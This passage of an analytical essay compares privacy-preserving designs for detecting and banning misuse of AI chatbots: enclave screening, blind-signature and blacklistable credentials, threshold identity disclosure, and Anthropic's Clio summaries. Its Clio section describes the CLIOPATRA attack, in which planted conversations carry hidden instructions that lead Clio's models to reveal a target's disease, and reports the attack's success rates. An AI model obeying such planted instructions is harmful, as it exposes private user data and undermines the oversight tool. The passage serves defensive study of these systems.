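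Noise also makes individual cheating hard to detect. A cheat who labels every prompt "harmless" would eventually stand out, because at ε = 3 an honest user with 100 harmless prompts has less than a 1% chance of getting no flags. But a cheat could avoid this by ignoring the prompts and sending "harmful" at random 4.7% of the time. The labels would then have the same distribution as those of an honest user whose prompts are all harmless, so no statistical test on the labels could reveal the cheating.

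The provider can check the label against the noisy text only if that text is still clear enough to show whether the request is harmful. In that case, the provider can run its own classifier and doesn't need the label. A fingerprint has the same problem, since the provider can verify it only to the extent that it can work out the prompt's meaning from the noisy text.

Honest users would therefore lose more privacy, while the people the system is meant to catch could avoid this by modifying a program on their own computers. To rely on these signals without seeing the original prompt, a provider would need proof that the user's software had calculated them correctly from that prompt.

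## Screening before obfuscation, and bans that need no identity

Special hardware called a secure enclave can supply that proof. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the exact code running inside. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that a user's software can check this certificate before it sends a prompt, and auditors can compare the certificate with fingerprints of the public source code.

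A misuse check and an obfuscator could both run in such an enclave:

1. The user's device checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.
2. The enclave decrypts the prompt and runs a misuse classifier on the original wording.
3. It adds noise to the prompt.
4. It signs the noisy text and the classifier's verdict together, so that nobody can attach the verdict to a different text.
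5. The provider's model answers only if the signature is valid and the verdict is "harmless".

The person who wants ransomware can no longer choose their own label, and the provider never sees the original prompt. The enclave could also refuse harmful prompts. Every text that reaches the provider would then have the same label, so the provider couldn't recognise the security tester by an unusual mixture of labels. But the provider also wouldn't learn who keeps asking for ransomware. To ban that person, the provider would need the enclave to report refusals for each account, and those reports would accumulate just as labels do.

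The check could instead run on the user's own device, if the device can attest that its software is unmodified. However, this gives a determined offender unlimited time to tamper with the hardware.

An enclave could also allow style comparison for bans and prevent it for other purposes, which noise can't do. Its code could compare new users' original prompts only with those of banned users, and report only matches. The whistleblower's named account wouldn't be in that collection, so the comparison couldn't link it to their anonymous account. None of the systems described below does this, and the comparison would make as many mistakes as it does elsewhere. Users would have to trust the provider's list of banned users, because an attestation identifies the code but not necessarily the data it works on.

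### Private inference in practice

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI models in protected hardware, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Because the model runs inside that hardware, the prompt needs no noise. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Screening a prompt and then adding noise would make sense mainly for a model too large or too costly to run this way.

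OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is the closest of these systems to a sealed misuse check. It is for business customers whose prompts OpenAI doesn't retain, or stores only in encrypted form with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* announced a rollout from September 2026. When the automated check finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal identifying the type of activity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Its staff can't read the flagged content unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, and OpenAI keeps them for manual review.

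Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that OpenAI's system looks for patterns across related interactions. The system could connect a series of individually harmless requests even where OpenAI keeps no readable copy, an ability that was missing in the case of the virologists' platform. But it hides only what business customers write. OpenAI still knows who they are, so it can ban their accounts as usual.

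In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that attestation and similar tools can technically enforce such limits on access. Outsiders can verify this enforcement only if they can inspect the code. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's system as hard to verify because its source is closed and no compiled program is available to inspect. It also describes Anthropic's white paper on the subject as only a high-level overview.

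Open code hasn't prevented failures either. In 2026 researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake login credentials to AI services and waited for somebody to use them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many companies' models, removed three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based inference. Miller reports that the breached server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

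At another company, NEAR AI, the hardware worked but the software inside it was faulty. In November 2026 an attacker got past a proxy, reached a control function that had no password, and ran malicious code. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August but had not found the other flaws that made the attack possible. Only one professional audit has covered any of the software these two companies share. In a screening enclave, an intruder like this could read the original prompts and might also sign harmful ones as harmless.

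### Signing a token without seeing it

An enclave can screen a prompt without identifying the user, but banning that user requires a way to recognise them later. Anonymous credentials can do this without revealing a name. The simplest kind uses blind signatures, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it.

In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by *N*. The numbers are such that raising a token to the power *d* and then to the power *e* gives the token back. Real systems use an *N* with hundreds of digits, but *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 are enough to show the steps:

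1. The user's software picks a random token *m*, here 5, and a random blinding factor *r*, here 2.
2. It sends the issuer $m r^e$, which is 5 × 8 = 40, or 7 after division by 33.
3. The issuer checks that the user has paid and raises 7 to the power *d*, which leaves 28.
4. The software divides this by *r* to get the signature, 14.
5. Later, through a connection that hides the user's address, the software presents the token 5 with its signature 14.
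6. The provider checks that 14³ leaves 5, and records the token as spent.

The division in step 4 works because

$$(m r^e)^d = m^d r$$

so removing *r* leaves the issuer's signature on *m*. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the provider sees 5 and 14. Another user's token could also have become 7 with a different blinding factor, so even if the two companies compare notes, the numbers don't reveal who bought which token.

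OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* reports that Apple's relay service and Google One's VPN use blind RSA signatures, and that the Privacy Pass internet standard uses a related method. An issuer that gives each account 100 tokens a day limits how much anyone can send. This would slow a mass operation, but it doesn't ban anyone. If a token arrives with a request for ransomware, the provider can't tell the issuer whose account to close.

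### Unlinkable inference

The Open Anonymity Project, started by the doctoral students Ken Liu and Erik Chi, applies blind signatures to chatbots. It aims for "unlinkable inference", in which a provider cannot link a person's sessions to their name or to each other. According to the project's *Open Anonymity Station*, a user first obtains blind-signed tickets and gives some to a server called a station, which checks them and issues a short-lived access key through OpenRouter. The user's browser then sends prompts directly with that key, so the prompts never pass through the station.

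Each session gets a new key. According to the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, an observer of 100 requests can't tell whether they came from 100 people or one. This holds for the keys, but the prompts remain readable, and the tests on real prompts showed that their content can link conversations. Liu accepts part of this in The Brave Technologist's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, saying that anonymity works for a question many people might ask, such as where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, but not for a therapy session that begins with the user's CV.

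Neither the project's README nor the interview explains how to stop an abusive user. A provider can block a key, but the same person can use their next ticket to get another. The provider could also refuse all keys from the station, but that would cut off everyone who uses it, just as banning a reseller's account cuts off all the reseller's customers.

### Banning somebody without a name

prince776, in *LLM-Tor*, an open-source proxy, adds a way to ban. It sends prompts through a moderation service, and every request carries two long-lived blind-signed tokens, one permanent and one that changes monthly. They act as a pseudonym. The proxy can block it without knowing who is behind it, and could also look for harmful projects spread over many requests. But all of a person's requests are now linked, so one prompt that contains their name can expose the rest. The whistleblower would have to be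 careful every time.

Blacklistable anonymous credentials avoid the permanent pseudonym. Each user has a secret number *x*, which the issuer has certified without seeing it. For every session, the user's software takes a new random number *b* and sends the tag

$$t = b^x$$

calculated in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from *b* and *t* to *x*. Tags from different sessions look unrelated. If a session turns out to be abusive, the provider puts its *b* and *t* on a public blacklist. From then on, everyone who connects must prove that their own *x* doesn't produce any tag on the list. They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The banned user can't produce the proof, and the provider never learns which of its other sessions were theirs.

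The basic method needs one check per entry, so a list of 10,000 bans means 10,000 checks each time somebody connects. The provider can also allow a few warnings before a ban by requiring users to prove that fewer than, say, three tags on the list are theirs, which would protect them from a single classifier mistake. OONI, which measures internet censorship with volunteers' help, wants its new credentials to prove a volunteer's blocklist status anonymously in this way. However, the provider still has to recognise the misuse within one session. If someone divides a harmful project into harmless requests and sends each in a new session, there is no abusive session to put on the list.

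Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose using money as well. A user deposits, for example, $100 in digital currency and makes 500 anonymous requests. Each request uses a numbered ticket and reveals one point on a secret line. The line's height at zero is the user's secret key, and its slope depends on the ticket number. Suppose the key is 7 and the slope is 3. One request reveals the point (2, 13), which is consistent with any key. If the user reuses the ticket, the second request reveals another point on the same line, (5, 22). The provider can then draw the line, find the key and claim the deposit.

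This catches people who cheat on payment, but a request for a weapon reveals only one point, so it isn't caught. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a request breaks its rules. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations, and a public record shows how often it destroys deposits. The ticket is designed not to reveal which deposit belongs to the user, and the original proposal doesn't explain how the system would find the right one. Blacklist proofs could make the user's credential useless instead.

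A former Hugging Face engineer points out in a reply to Crapis and Buterin that response times and answer lengths could link requests even when the tickets don't. The engineer suggests limiting prompts and answers to a few fixed sizes, which would add about 20–40% to the cost because of unused space.

### The price of coming back

A ban on a credential works only if the offender can't easily get another. Suppose a new credential requires a $50 deposit, and the provider catches an offender after 20 harmful requests on average. Each harmful request then costs the offender about $2.50. This might discourage an individual but not a company trying to copy a rival's model, and it would also exclude honest users who can't spare $50.

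Requiring an identity document for each credential would be stricter. It would bring back the identity checks that the whistleblower wanted to avoid, but in a less harmful form, because the issuer would know only that they hold a credential, not what they do with it. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a similar separation for age checks, where users identify themselves once and later present an anonymous credential. An employer who learns that the whistleblower holds a credential gains little if a million people hold one, but can narrow the suspects to 50 if only 50 people do.

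Offenders could also steal credentials. *Anonymous credentials* warns that a thief can copy a stolen credential many times without detection, since it isn't naturally traceable to a user. Limiting each credential to a fixed number of tickets reduces the damage, but a blacklist would lock out the rightful owner along with the thief.

Blacklistable credentials would fit well with enclave screening. A classifier in the enclave would check the original prompt, and if it detected misuse, the session's tag would go on the blacklist. The provider could then keep the offender out while seeing only noisy text, a verdict and a tag that reveals nothing about the user. But it couldn't check whether the verdict was right. To appeal, as OpenAI's customers can, a nurse wrongly flagged as a poisoner would have to reveal the prompt.

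### Identities that several parties must open

Sometimes a ban isn't enough, and the police need to know who somebody is. Conditional disclosure records an identity in encrypted form, and several organisations must agree before anyone can read it. Threshold encryption enforces this by splitting the decryption key among them. If two shares are required, the key can again be the height of a line at zero, with each organisation holding one point on the line. Any two organisations can combine their points to find the key, but a single point reveals nothing about it. Requiring more shares takes a curve of higher degree.

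*SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) applies this to Tor, which hides users' internet addresses by passing traffic through several relays. The user first obtains a certificate for their current internet address. The relays check that the certificate is genuine without reading it, and the last relay stores the address in encrypted form. If the police see suspicious traffic leave the network, they submit a justified request to a consortium of independent organisations. If the consortium votes in favour, it decrypts the address for the police alone. A ledger records every request, and the details are published after a delay so that suspects aren't warned but the public can eventually spot abuse.

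The approach is technically feasible. Wagner and colleagues measured almost no loss of speed compared with Tor, and calculate that storing encrypted identities for two years would take at most 636 terabytes for a network of Tor's size. They hope to attract people who avoid Tor because of its association with crime. They cite a survey in which 61% of Americans wanted to do more to protect their privacy, but only 2% had used an anonymity network.

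The social problems are harder. Users must trust the consortium as a whole, and whoever runs the database can see the metadata of all outgoing connections. The researchers warn that the authorities might target whistleblowers and critical journalists, and want the consortium to be able to refuse such requests. The ledger would reveal a pattern of abuse only after some people had lost their anonymity. The consortium's members could also agree, or be pressured, to extend a system built for terrorism cases to lesser offences, without any change to the encryption.

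An AI provider could make such a scheme a condition of access, but the address wouldn't always lead to the offender. The residential proxies used in the distillation campaigns would point to someone else's home. And since only the police learn the result, the provider would still need credentials to recognise a returning user.

The consortium could hold a key that decrypts users' original prompts instead of one that reveals their identities. The user's software would encrypt the original prompt and send it with the noisy version, so that the consortium could decrypt it during an investigation. But a dishonest user who asked for ransomware could encrypt a harmless prompt, such as a recipe request, in place of the real one. The relays in SELDOM can check that an address certificate is genuine, but checking that an encrypted prompt matches its noisy version would require an enclave or a much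 more complicated proof.

### Summaries instead of conversations

A provider can also keep readable prompts and restrict what its staff see. Anthropic does this in research with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A small model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar answers and discards groups below a minimum size. A larger model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and another model checks the descriptions for private information.

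When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said the tool was already helping to improve its safety measures. In 2026 the company let three outside research groups each use Clio to study roughly 250,000 conversations. Some of the summaries described violations of Anthropic's rules. The company passes such findings to its safeguards team, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). These findings can reveal a new kind of misuse but not who is responsible, so a ban requires other tools. Anthropic also still has the conversations, so users have to trust it completely.

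*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an outsider might extract private information from these summaries. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn what disease they mentioned to the chatbot. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to preserve the details and put the disease in the summary. Clio then publishes a summary only if the target's conversation joins the group and brings the total to 50.

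The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and 100 invented medical ones as targets. With Claude models, the planted conversations ended up in the same group as the target 43% of the time. The best version of the attack named the right disease for 39% of targets, versus 22% for a model guessing from the known details alone. With Qwen models, the attack named the right disease for 81% of targets. A more cautious version guessed only when a summary revealed a disease. With Claude, it guessed for 17% of targets and was right every time.

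Larger collections were safer. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack with Claude worked for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A real study also analyses only a sample of all conversations. If it includes one in every 100, the target's conversation has a 1% chance of being in the sample, which would reduce the 2% success rate to about one in 5,000. The attacker would also have to plant about 5,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample.

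Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It later gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries of the 2026 studies. The team identified no one, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study.

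Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. The Imperial team received finished summaries, so it couldn't plant any conversations. Outside researchers, or people they know, might learn enough about a planned study to prepare. Planting 5,000 conversations would be easy for anyone with the resources of the distillation campaigns. The sampling is still a strong defence for any particular person, but it guarantees nothing to the few whose conversations are included.

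Ordinary differential privacy could provide a formal guarantee for these summaries because, like a census, they describe many people at once. Annamalai and colleagues mention a system called URANIA that already offers such guarantees.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Whom users must trust | What the provider learns | How it stops a repeat offender | Evidence on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
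| Enclave screening | The chip maker, the enclave's code and whoever configures it | A verdict, plus the noisy text if the model runs outside | It refuses each harmful prompt, but a ban needs an account or credential | OpenAI has announced a related system; screening followed by noise appears untested |
| Anonymous credentials | The issuer, if it checks identities | Readable prompts without a name, though their content may reveal one | A blacklist, a blocked pseudonym or a lost deposit, if new credentials are hard to get | No test against offenders in the AI proposals |
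| Threshold disclosure | Enough members of the consortium, and the database operator | The user's traffic, but not their address | The police may learn an address after a vote; the provider gets no ban | SELDOM's tests covered speed and storage |
| Aggregate summaries | The provider | It keeps the conversations, but researchers see only summaries | It doesn't; other tools must find the account | Clio has found real violations of Anthropic's rules |

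Clio is the only one of these systems with a record of finding real misuse, and it also leaves the provider with the most data. For the others, a useful test would be to ban a group of volunteers, pay them to get back in, and count how many succeed and how many innocent users the system blocks.
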